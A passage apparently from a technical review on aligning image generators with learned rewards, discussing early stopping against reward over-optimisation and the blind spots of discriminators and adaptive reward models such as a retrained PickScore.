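Stopping training early also limits drift and requires no extra computation. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) objects that early stopping ends training before the collapse without removing its causes. Stopping early also gives up any improvement the generator would have made with further training.

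Knowing when to stop training is harder. The training score keeps rising, so the decision must be based on human judgment or a held-out measure. In experiments by Hong and colleagues, none of the three general scores left out of training rose consistently under any reward, so there was no clear peak at which to stop. None of the rewards noticeably reduced artifacts at any stage, so an earlier version of the generator would also have had them.

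### Blind spots of the opponent

A discriminator or adaptive measure can respond only to differences that reach it. Odena and colleagues' discriminator, whose first layer skipped every second position, added a pattern to the images instead of removing one. In the DINOv2 experiment by Mao and colleagues, only the classifier on top could learn, so it could not recover anything that the frozen features had lost. AdvFD changes the features themselves, but in small steps from a pretrained network.

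A discriminator is also limited by the images it learns to treat as real. By the formula for $D^*$, it doesn't penalize a flaw that is equally common in the real and generated images. If Qwen-Image gives some textures a faint grid, a discriminator that learns from its pictures as real examples won't penalize another generator for producing the same grid equally often.

Adaptation may also leave part of the original bias in place. Even with the retrained PickScore, the evaluators preferred the aesthetics of the new images to those of the untrained Stable Diffusion 3's images, but tended to rate the new images lower on quality.
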